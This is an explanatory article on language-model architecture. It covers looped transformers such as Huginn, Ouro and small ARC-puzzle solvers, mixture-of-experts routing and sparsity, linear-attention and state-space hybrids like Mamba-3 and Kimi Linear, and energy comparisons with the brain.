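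A model can run a fixed number of passes, or it can stop when another pass barely changes its prediction. When Huginn used the second method, it took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Stopping this way hardly changed its score on a test of conversation.

The idea predates today's large language models. In 2019, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues published the Universal Transformer, which applies shared layers repeatedly and learns when to halt. Its training penalizes long computations, according to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026). Also in 2019, Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models, which search directly for a state that another pass would leave unchanged, z* = f(z*, x), like √2 in the example. Training can then calculate derivatives from that final state without storing the passes that led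 to it.

### What a loop costs

Suppose that each layer has 100 million parameters and takes 200 million FLOPs per token to run.

| Network | Parameters | Layers in sequence | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, run once | 0.8 billion | 8 | 1.6 billion |
| 8 layers, run four times | 0.8 billion | 32 | 6.4 billion |
| 32 different layers | 3.2 billion | 32 | 6.4 billion |

Looping reduces the memory needed for parameters and adds sequential steps, but it takes as much arithmetic as an ordinary network of the same effective depth unless it stops early. It also doesn't automatically reduce other memory use. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software keeps a separate set for every layer in every loop. The looped network in the table would therefore store as many keys and values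 as the 32-layer one.

Reusing parameters can still save time when fetching them from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), cites a test of a 125-million-parameter model on an iPhone. Running each of its 30 layers twice in a row raised the time per pass only from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds, presumably because fetching parameters was the bottleneck. A model with 60 different layers took 29.0 milliseconds. Repeating the layers also improved average accuracy on common-sense questions slightly, from 46.3% to 47.0%.

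A network with a fixed number of loops also has a fixed depth, so the theoretical limit on a single pass still applies unless the number of loops grows with the size of the problem. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that a looped transformer can reproduce m steps of a written chain of thought in m loops. But Le and colleagues note that this construction also needs m extra token positions and a wider state, so the loops alone don't account for its power.

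### Looped language models

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are in the looped block. With 32 loops it has an effective depth of 132 layers and does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues trained it on about 800 billion tokens, varying the number of loops at random around an average of 32 so that it would work at different depths. To save memory, they sent derivatives back through only the last eight loops.

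On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn scored 0% with one loop and 42% with 32 loops, writing out its reasoning in both cases. OLMo-7B, an open model with twice Huginn's parameters and three times its training text, scored 7%, but its successor OLMo 2 scored 66%. Huginn's training text was weighted heavily towards mathematics and code, which makes the comparisons with the OLMo models hard to interpret.

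Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without loops, with the same number of parameters, on the same first 180 billion tokens. It scored 2% on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 10% at that point. Training the looped model took roughly ten times the computation. The result shows that the loops improved performance, but not whether a larger ordinary network would have used the computation better.

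In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used much more training data, 7.7 trillion tokens. Their Ouro models, from a team led by researchers at ByteDance and several universities, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run all their layers four times. The table compares their scores, in percent, with those of ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, all before training as reasoning models.

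| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67 | 73 | 75 | 77 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71 | 71 | 80 | 78 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79 | 73 | 82 | 83 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82 | 60 | 91 | 62 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74 | 77 | 79 | 85 |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency, which is fair for memory. But with four loops, the smaller Ouro does as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with more than five billion parameters, so it takes more computation to run than the 4-billion-parameter model it roughly matches. Training it did take less than half as much computation as training Qwen3, because Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The training texts also differed, with Ouro's later stages concentrating on mathematics, code and worked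 answers, which may explain some of its large lead on MATH500.

Small controlled experiments by the same team show more clearly what loops add. The team trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts each could store. The models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. The team then had models work out nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, keeping only remainders after division by 23, and give the answer without writing any steps.

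| Layers | Times run | Accuracy on the longest expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 92.2% |
| 6 | 2 | 35.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 34.8% |

The last four networks use the same amount of computation, so sharing parameters itself helped here. A network that applies the same layers on every pass is well suited to a task that requires the same few rules at every level of nesting. Ordinary text also requires knowledge of many facts, for which the number of parameters matters more.

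Saunshi and colleagues found the same division in language models trained on 250 billion tokens. A network of 12 layers run twice averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for one with 24 different layers, but it predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. Too much sharing removed the advantage in mathematics, as four layers run six times averaged 4.5 points below the 24-layer network.

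### Loops and scaling laws

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of a loop in parameters. They trained models with one, two, four and eight loops at the same effective depth, and replaced N in the Chinchilla formula with

N_once + r^φ · N_loop

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_loop is the number inside, and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding a new one, and if φ were 0, running it again would add nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, so running a block four times is as good as having 1.9 different blocks, but takes four times the computation of running it once.

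In one example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. These figures imply that about 190 million parameters are inside the loop and 220 million outside. Four loops use the compute of four times as many looped parameters (220 + 4 × 190 is about 980), but improve prediction only as much as having 1.9 times as many would (220 + 1.9 × 190 is about 580). By this measure, a developer with fixed training compute and plenty of text should add new layers instead of loops.

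Chen and colleagues are less pessimistic about loops, but their experiments don't show that the better scaling exponents come from sharing parameters. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a standard transformer needed about 1.26 times as much computation to match a network that ran its middle block twice, and 1.25 times as much to match one that ran the block once with the same rescaling step. The second pass therefore added almost nothing. Increasing the loops from two to four partway through training raised the advantage to 1.36, and giving every pass its own parameters raised it to 1.55.

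Sharing parameters therefore kept the better exponent from rescaling and growth, but required more computation, by a roughly constant factor. The 7.4-billion-parameter model that confirmed the forecast had separate parameters for each pass, so it isn't evidence for looping. On fresh text, the best number of passes was between one and two at every budget tested.

When models instead made ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, the best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Adding loops matched the best loss of carefully tuned larger networks with 2.2 times less computation. Adding layers with their own parameters did not, which led Chen and colleagues to suggest that overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, not how many layers it runs. If that holds for much larger models, loops will become more useful as developers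 run out of new text.

Loops might also combine well with designs that use only some of their parameters for each token. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) proposes one formula for both, and Chen and colleagues cite another study in which the savings from combining the two grew with scale. That study's data and design are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it.

### Tiny networks and ARC puzzles

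The strongest claims for looping came from very small networks that solve puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented HRM, a network with only 27 million parameters and no pretraining on text. In each cycle, a fast module updates its state twice, then a slow module uses the result to update once. The cycle runs twice to produce an answer. An outer loop feeds the final states back in for up to 16 rounds, and training corrects the parameters after every round. HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

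HRM computes its derivatives with a shortcut from deep equilibrium models. For example, if a loop repeats z ← ½z + θ, where θ is a parameter, the state z settles at 2θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is 2. Tracing the effect of θ back through all the passes gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which also adds up to 2. HRM keeps only the first term, 1, which has the right sign but is half the correct size. The theory behind the shortcut also assumes that the state has settled, but *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) points out that HRM stops after a few passes, when the state probably hasn't settled.

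Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. It keeps the question, a current answer and a scratch state. In each cycle, the network updates the scratch state six times and then the answer once. It runs three cycles in each of up to 16 rounds. Training sends derivatives through all seven updates in the last cycle, which raised accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles to 87.4%, from 56.5% with HRM's shortcut. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 5.0% for HRM. Training for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100 chips.

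More layers made TRM worse, apparently because it overfitted the small training set. More recursion helped only up to an effective depth of 42 layers per round, where Sudoku accuracy peaked. At 72 layers, accuracy fell to 84.2%.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, and then changed its components one at a time. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two modules, it scored within about five points of HRM without any tuning. The outer loop mattered far more, as one round of refinement added 13 points over none, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.

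Most of that benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a released version of TRM, which scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the last. Running the model on 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted copies of each puzzle and combining its answers by vote helped more, raising its score from 29.25% to 40%. So neither network's score depended mainly on long chains of internal reasoning when answering.

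These scores also measure something different from a language model's. A person or a language model receives a puzzle's worked examples when answering, whereas HRM receives only a grid and an identification number for the puzzle. It must have already learned which rule goes with that number by training on the puzzle's examples. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or random number, its score fell from 40% to zero.

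The test answers stay out of training, so this is a legitimate way to learn a rule from a few examples, and ARC Prize put the cost for HRM at only $1.48 a puzzle, including training. But each new puzzle requires new training, and people supply part of the knowledge by choosing changes to the puzzle, such as swapping colours, that leave the rule intact. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 puzzles it would face, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31% instead of 41%, so little of its ability came from other puzzles. General ability requires transfer to new kinds of problem, which neither network has shown. The version of TRM that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes.

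### Where looping breaks down

Repeating a block makes training less stable because its small effects compound with each pass. A disturbance that grows by 10% per pass is 21 times its original size after 32 passes, while one that shrinks by 10% per pass falls to 3%, leaving the later passes little to work with. Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before Huginn. In one, the state became the same for every token. In the other, the loss looked normal, but the model had learned not to use the incoming state, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. They fixed both problems by changing how the layers rescale their inputs and outputs and by taking much smaller training steps. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops and reduced the number to four after sudden jumps in the loss.

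Each extra loop also helps less than the one before, and running more loops than the model was trained with can make its results worse. The table shows the scores, in percent, of Ouro, which was trained with four loops, when it is run with different numbers of loops.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base model, MMLU | 41 | 60 | 67 | 67 | 66 | 64 |
| 2.6B reasoning model, AIME 2024 | 3 | 52 | 70 | 65 | 56 | 39 |

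A looped model can benefit from extra loops on a harder problem only if its training has prepared it to. Huginn was trained with varied numbers of loops for this purpose, and it tolerates a wide range, but each doubling roughly halves its speed. On one graphics card it produced 726 tokens a second with 8 loops, 380 with 16 and 201 with 32. According to Le and colleagues, its accuracy at those settings was 58.5%, 64.7% and 65.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. A table by Geiping and colleagues gives much lower scores for 8 and 16 loops, though their chart of the same test also shows that 8 loops are nearly enough.

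Stopping early should recover some of the speed. Ouro has a gate that estimates after each loop whether to stop. With an average of 2.5 loops, it scored 66% on MMLU, only a point below its score with four. But Le and colleagues report that the released software runs all four loops and then uses the answer from an earlier one. Tokens that stop at different times can also leave parts of a chip idle. In tests, better scheduling raised the number of tokens processed per second by 30% to 53%, not counting the time needed to decide when to stop. Varying the number of loops also interfered with reinforcement learning on Ouro, because fast text-generation software is designed for a fixed path through the network. Using four loops every time avoided that problem but still brought no improvement.

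Memory was easier to save. While generating text, Ouro can discard the keys and values from every loop but the last, which leaves a quarter of the usual amount to store. This lowered its GSM8K score by less than 0.1 points and its MATH500 score by two points. Keeping only the keys and values from the first loop drastically lowered both scores.

Another drawback is that people can't read the computation inside a loop the way they can read a written chain of thought. After each of Ouro's loops, the output layer can show which token the model would choose at that point, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these intermediate answers match the final one more faithfully than written reasoning does. But they don't show why the model would choose those answers. Ouro runs only four loops, so the hidden computation is fairly short, and its reasoning versions also write out their steps. The concern would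 be greater for a model that replaced most of its written reasoning with hundreds of loops.

Companies disclose so little about design that outsiders can't tell whether any leading model uses loops. Vegesna and Dahal give a figure of about 100 layers for leading models, but that doesn't show how many times a model runs each layer. Huginn and Ouro have at most 3.5 billion parameters, which is too small to show how well looping would work in a model as large as the leading ones.

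## Using less computation for each token

A mixture of experts adds parameters while leaving the arithmetic for each token almost unchanged, whereas a looped network does more arithmetic with the same parameters. Most large open models of 2026 use a mixture of experts, and many also replace part of the attention step with layers whose computation grows more slowly as the text gets longer. Developers have therefore tried both changes in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, a size that looped networks have only begun to reach. GLM-5.4, an open model of about 750 billion parameters from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice.

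### Routing tokens to experts

In a mixture of experts, many smaller perceptron networks, the experts, take the place of a layer's single perceptron step, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the calculation for a token whose vector is u:

1. Each expert i has a learned vector eᵢ. The router computes a score between 0 and 1, sᵢ = sigmoid(u·eᵢ), which is higher when u and eᵢ point in similar directions.
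2. It picks the K experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each chosen score by the sum of the chosen scores, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. The output is u + F₀(u) + the sum of gᵢFᵢ(u) over the chosen experts, where Fᵢ is expert i and F₀ is a shared expert that runs for every token.

If four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and K is 2, only the first two run, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

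For each token, DeepSeek-V3 runs eight of 256 experts, which leaves about an eighteenth of the model active, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). That is 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. At two FLOPs per parameter, a token takes about 74 billion FLOPs, compared with about 1.3 trillion for a network that used all its parameters. Neither figure counts the comparisons between tokens in attention.

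The computation needed for training falls in the same proportion. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, at 6 FLOPs per active parameter for each token. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token, and its training took about 11 times as much computation. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed every other open model of the time, though its data and training methods also contributed to that result. The company estimated the training cost at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs.

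A router can ruin training by sending most tokens to a few experts. Only the experts that run for a token learn from it, so popular experts improve and receive more tokens while the rest learn little. Researchers call this routing collapse. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the other chips have to wait for those that hold the popular experts. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty diverts tokens from the experts that suit them best.

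DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, which the router adds to the score only when it picks experts. After every training step, the bias falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones. If the second expert in the example is overloaded and its bias has dropped to −0.15, it ranks at 0.45, below the third expert's 0.5, so the third runs in its place. The weights still come from the original scores, 0.9 and 0.5, so they are about 0.64 and 0.36. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

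### Memory and communication

The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so the hardware has to hold all of them. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100 chips can store. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more chips, according to its product site (Kimi, 2026).

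A server also has to fetch more parameters from memory than the share of active parameters suggests. For a single token, a chip fetches eight of 256 experts in a layer, or 3%. If a server processes 100 tokens from different users together and the routing is roughly random, 96% of the experts will be used, each for only about three tokens. The chips then fetch nearly the whole layer but do little arithmetic with each expert. A provider has to process far more tokens at once before its costs fall by about as much as the arithmetic does.

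Experts are also on different chips, so each token's vector must be sent to its experts and back in every layer. Using experts therefore loses much of the communication advantage of wide layers, because it reduces the arithmetic and adds data transfers. In DeepSeek-V3, communication between machines would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek hid most of this delay by having chips process one group of tokens while another group's vectors were being sent. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

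### How sparse a model should be

The best share of active parameters depends on what the developer holds fixed. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) held training computation fixed and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256 without changing how many ran. The loss fell with each reduction in the active share, down to the lowest tested, 0.8%. The reduction in computation also grew with the size of the training run, which would mean a better exponent in the scaling law as well as a better constant. But the largest run used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

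*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds terms for sparsity to the Chinchilla formula and finds the same pattern. At every budget, the best sparse model has more parameters in total, uses fewer of them per token, and reaches a lower loss. These budgets count only arithmetic, but a real cluster also has to store the extra parameters and move tokens between them.

The best share of parameters to use for each token is different if memory is the limit. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) estimates the best share for a given total size as 40% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 22% for one with 671 billion, the size of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5%. Raising this to 22% would lower its loss, according to the paper's formula, but would require four times as much computation for each token. The paper also calculates a lower optimum that takes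 efficiency into account, and most commercial models use a share between the two.

The table shows how the share has changed in some well-known open models. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | late 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
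| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Tencent Hy4 | November 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6.4% |

Most of the large open models in Raschka's autumn 2026 list use between 3% and 6% of their parameters per token. The steep fall in this share came before 2026, and the share even rose slightly from Moonshot's K2 to its K3. Raschka warns in *active parameter ratio* that this number leaves out routing overhead, hardware efficiency, and the computation attention requires.

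### Why attention gets expensive

A mixture of experts does not change the attention step. Each attention head compares every token with itself and all the tokens before it, so each head makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. For a text a thousand times longer, the perceptron steps need a thousand times as much arithmetic, and the comparisons need about a million times as much.

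In a short text, comparing tokens with one another adds little arithmetic. A layer of the original transformer has about three million weights, which take six million FLOPs per token. Comparing a token with t others and adding up their values takes about 4 × 512 × t FLOPs, so the two amounts are equal at about 3,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the comparisons for the last token would take over 300 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the layer. In wider models, the text must be longer before the two amounts are equal, because doubling the width quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the arithmetic for each comparison. A mixture of experts does less of the other arithmetic, so the comparisons match it in a shorter text.

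Memory is often the more pressing problem. For each new token, a model has to read the stored keys and values of all the earlier ones, which *Every Attention Matters* (2025) identifies as a key limit on generation speed. Raschka lists a 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026 that uses full attention in every layer and stores 208 kilobytes for each token. At its maximum length of 524,288 tokens, the keys and values for a single text take up about 110 gigabytes, while the model's parameters take up 66.

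### A memory of fixed size

Attention needs all the earlier keys because softmax has to turn a new set of scores into weights for each query. Without softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of vⱼ(kⱼ·q) over the tokens so far. Each term equals (vⱼkⱼᵀ)q, where vⱼkⱼᵀ is a table with every entry of vⱼ multiplied by every entry of kⱼ. The layer can therefore add up the tables as the tokens arrive and multiply only the total, S, by the query:

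Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Sₜqₜ

This is linear attention. The size of S doesn't depend on the length of the text, so each new token takes the same amount of computation, and the total grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

State-space layers come from the mathematics of control systems but lead to nearly the same calculation. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, the latest version of the best-known design, write the update of its predecessor, Mamba-2, as

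hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here h is the memory, x is the input and y is the output. B acts as a key and C as a query. αₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory remains, and γₜ sets how strongly the new token affects it. The layer computes these quantities from the current token, so it can learn to keep a name in memory and let filler words fade.

Unlike an LSTM's update, the update above only scales the memory and adds to it, so training can still run in parallel. Chips divide a training text into chunks, compare the tokens within each chunk directly, as attention does, and pass only the memory from one chunk to the next.

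The drawback is that stored values can interfere with each other. Suppose keys have two entries and values are single numbers. A layer that stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1) has the memory (5, 3), and each key retrieves its value exactly. If the layer then stores 2 under (0.6, 0.8), the memory becomes (6.2, 4.6). The first key now returns 6.2 instead of 5, and the new key returns 7.4 instead of 2. The Hopfield network has the same weakness when its stored patterns overlap.

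A better update rule can reduce the damage. Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention used in several recent models, combines fading with a correction called the delta rule. Before writing, the layer looks up what the memory already returns for the new key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference. In the example, (5, 3) returns 5.4 for the key (0.6, 0.8), so the layer writes −3.4 under that key, which then returns exactly 2. But the first key now returns 2.96. No rule can keep three independent values in a memory of two numbers. Real memories are far bigger, but their size stays fixed as the text grows. Each Mamba layer in NVIDIA's model holds about half a million numbers, based on the dimensions in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

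### Tests of recall and tracking

Lahoti and colleagues trained transformers and several fixed-memory designs, with 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. They also trained hybrids with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. The table gives the largest models' percentage scores on tests where the answer appears earlier in the text.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Hybrid |
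|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (facts from medical-device filings) | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| SWDE (facts from web pages) | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

Mamba-3 did much worse than the transformer on the first two tests, which require finding an exact detail in a document full of similar ones. It came close on TriviaQA, where a model may have learned the answer in training. Adding a few attention layers removed the weakness, and the resulting hybrid beat the transformer on three of the four tests.

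Fixed memory has an advantage on texts longer than those in training. All the models trained on passages of about 2,000 tokens. When Lahoti and colleagues hid a simple fact in a text twice that long, Mamba-3 found it 88% of the time and the transformer never did. They suspect the transformer failed because of how it marks positions. The hybrid in the table found the fact only 36% of the time. A small change to how it rescales its vectors raised this to 100% but lowered its FDA score to 52.4%. The researchers say hybrids often behave unintuitively.

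Mamba-3 can also solve parity, the problem that Minsky and Papert's restricted perceptrons could not solve. The memory has to flip at every 1, but Mamba-2 multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, which can only shrink it. Mamba-3 rotates the memory, and half a turn for every 1 is enough to solve parity. On sequences longer than those in training, Mamba-3 scored 100% and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, on a scale where guessing scores about zero.

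This doesn't remove the limit on what a single pass can compute. Lahoti and colleagues cite a proof by William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal that practical state-space layers stay within TC⁰, so they are not expected to solve the five-cup shell game at every length. In theory, some extended versions of the delta rule can go further and track any fixed number of states.

On ordinary text prediction, the differences were small. At 1.5 billion parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 10.51, standard Mamba-3 had 10.35, and a variant that does up to four times as much arithmetic had 10.24. The additional arithmetic takes little extra time because it uses idle capacity. When Mamba generates text, it does about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves, while an H100 can do about 295. The variant's average accuracy on a set of common-sense and science questions was 57.6%, compared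 with 55.4% for the transformer. Its loss was about 0.026 lower than the transformer's at both the smallest and the largest size, so its advantage stayed about the same over an eightfold range of sizes.

Mamba-3's speed advantage over a transformer depends on the length of the text. With a prompt and an answer of 512 tokens each, Mamba-3 took about the same time as Llama-3.2-1B, a slightly smaller transformer. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer took seven times as long. The whole gain came from generating the answer, since the transformer read the prompt faster at every length tested.

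### Hybrids in large models

Designers now combine full attention, which recalls exactly but needs more and more computation as the text gets longer, with fixed-size memory, which needs less computation but loses information. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives this trade-off as the reason for building models mostly from Mamba-2 and expert layers. The models keep a few attention layers so that information can still pass from any token to any other.

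The best controlled comparison at a useful size comes from Moonshot. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens each, using the same recipe. Their hybrid has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a version of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over forgetting, for every layer of full attention. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the team chose this ratio by experiment. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, *Kimi Linear* reports scores of 51.0 for this hybrid, 47.9 for one with ordinary Gated DeltaNet layers, and 47.2 for full attention.

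The hybrid ran at about the same speed as full attention on that test, which used 4,000 tokens. According to the model card from Moonshot AI, it was four times as fast on a test of finding information in 128,000-token texts, and generated each token 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens. It also stored up to 75% fewer keys and values, as expected, since three quarters of its layers store none. The amount of computation still grows with the square of the text's length, because the remaining quarter of the layers compare every token with every other.

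Zhang and colleagues claim that theirs is the first such hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons, including after reinforcement learning. The shared training recipe makes the claim credible, though Moonshot designed both the hybrid and the test. Evidence for other large hybrids is weaker. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports better accuracy than similar open models, but those models learned from different data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen models use the same three-to-one ratio as Kimi Linear, with Gated DeltaNet as the layer that uses less computation.

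Raschka's catalogue lists each model's mix of layers and the memory it needs per token. The last row is the coding model, which uses full attention in every layer.

| Model | Total parameters | Fixed-memory layers | Attention layers | Kilobytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 | 27 |
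| Coding model | 33 billion | 0 | 52 | 208 |

Part of the difference comes from how the remaining attention layers compress or share their keys and values. Kimi K3, for example, stores a short vector from which it can rebuild the keys and values.

Many other large models keep attention in every layer and restrict which tokens it reads. Some layers read only the last few hundred or few thousand tokens. Others use a small learned component, an indexer, to select which tokens to read. Moonshot adopted an indexer in November 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The model keeps K3's 69 fixed-memory layers. Its other 24 layers now read at most 2,048 selected positions for each query, but all earlier tokens remain available for the next query. This avoids the forgetting that occurs with a fixed memory but doesn't save storage, and the memory per token rose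 from 27 to 33 kilobytes.

### Where the savings go

Kimi K3 combines both changes, and Raschka describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. In Moonshot's own tests, it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beats the other models in the comparison. These results are stronger evidence than there is so far for links within a layer or for loops, because they show that a model with these changes can come close to the best. They don't show how much the changes contributed, since nobody has published a model of that size with full attention for comparison.

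Moonshot estimates that K3 converts computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, because of its new design and better data and training methods. The company built a larger model, though it could have used this gain to match K2 with less than half the computation. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2 and uses 3.25 times as many for each token. Moonshot called it the latest step in a "sustained push at the scaling frontier."

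Mixtures of experts and hybrids therefore extend the scaling approach. They change the design substantially, so their success is evidence against the idea that developers need only enlarge the transformer of 2017. But the networks are still stacks of layers that learn mainly by predicting the next token, and the scaling laws for experts favour more parameters. Attention that needs less computation also makes longer chains of thought practical, which encourages developers to use more computation when running the model. A buyer who needs only a model as capable as last year's can keep the savings, but a company competing to build the best model has good reason to spend them on more computation.

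## Different neurons and different chips

Mixtures of experts and fixed-size memories still consist of units that compute weighted sums, and they run on ordinary graphics processors. Some researchers want to replace the units, the chips or both. They usually point out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 graphics processor draws up to 700.

### Energy per answer

Comparing power alone is misleading, because the data center may be answering millions of people at once while a brain holds one conversation. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares energy per token instead. People speak about 100 to 300 words a minute. At two tokens per word, a 20-watt brain uses 2 to 6 joules per token. Language models running on a fairly modest chip, the NVIDIA A10, use a similar amount or less. The models in this comparison only had to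 score as well as GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, but estimates for modern chatbots are similar. If a typical query takes 0.3 watt-hours and the answer has 500 tokens, the model uses about 2 joules per token.

Tokens are a crude measure of work, so it also helps to compare whole tasks. The IEA estimates that an agent request with reasoning takes about 50 watt-hours, enough to run a human brain for two and a half hours. The agent therefore uses less energy than a person's brain would on a job that takes the person all day, but about 15 times as much on a job that takes ten minutes.

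The brain's clearest advantage is in learning. A brain running at 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, and training Grok 4 took nearly 90,000 times as much energy, though this comparison again leaves out evolution and the number of people who share one model. Olin-Ammentorp adds that a person can change a response within seconds of being corrected, while changing a model's parameters requires more training.

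The brain's lead is smaller when we count operations instead of words. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, acts when an electrical pulse called a spike reaches it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule, assuming 0.7 spikes a second. (The paper prints 500 billion synapses, but this result requires 500 trillion.) An H100 at full speed performs about 1.4 trillion FLOPs per joule with 16-bit numbers and twice as many operations with 8-bit ones. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) claims a 300-fold lead for the brain, but assumes that an H100 performs only 10¹³ operations per second, about a hundredth of its maximum. Correcting this reduces the lead to about 3.5-fold. None of these ratios is exact, because nobody knows how much arithmetic a synaptic operation is equivalent to.

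### One neuron and seven layers

A real neuron does much more than compute a weighted sum. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London used standard equations to simulate how a large neuron from the cerebral cortex responds to thousands of random inputs, then trained networks to predict the response. According to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021), accurate predictions required five to eight layers. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units. A single hidden unit was enough to imitate a simple neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

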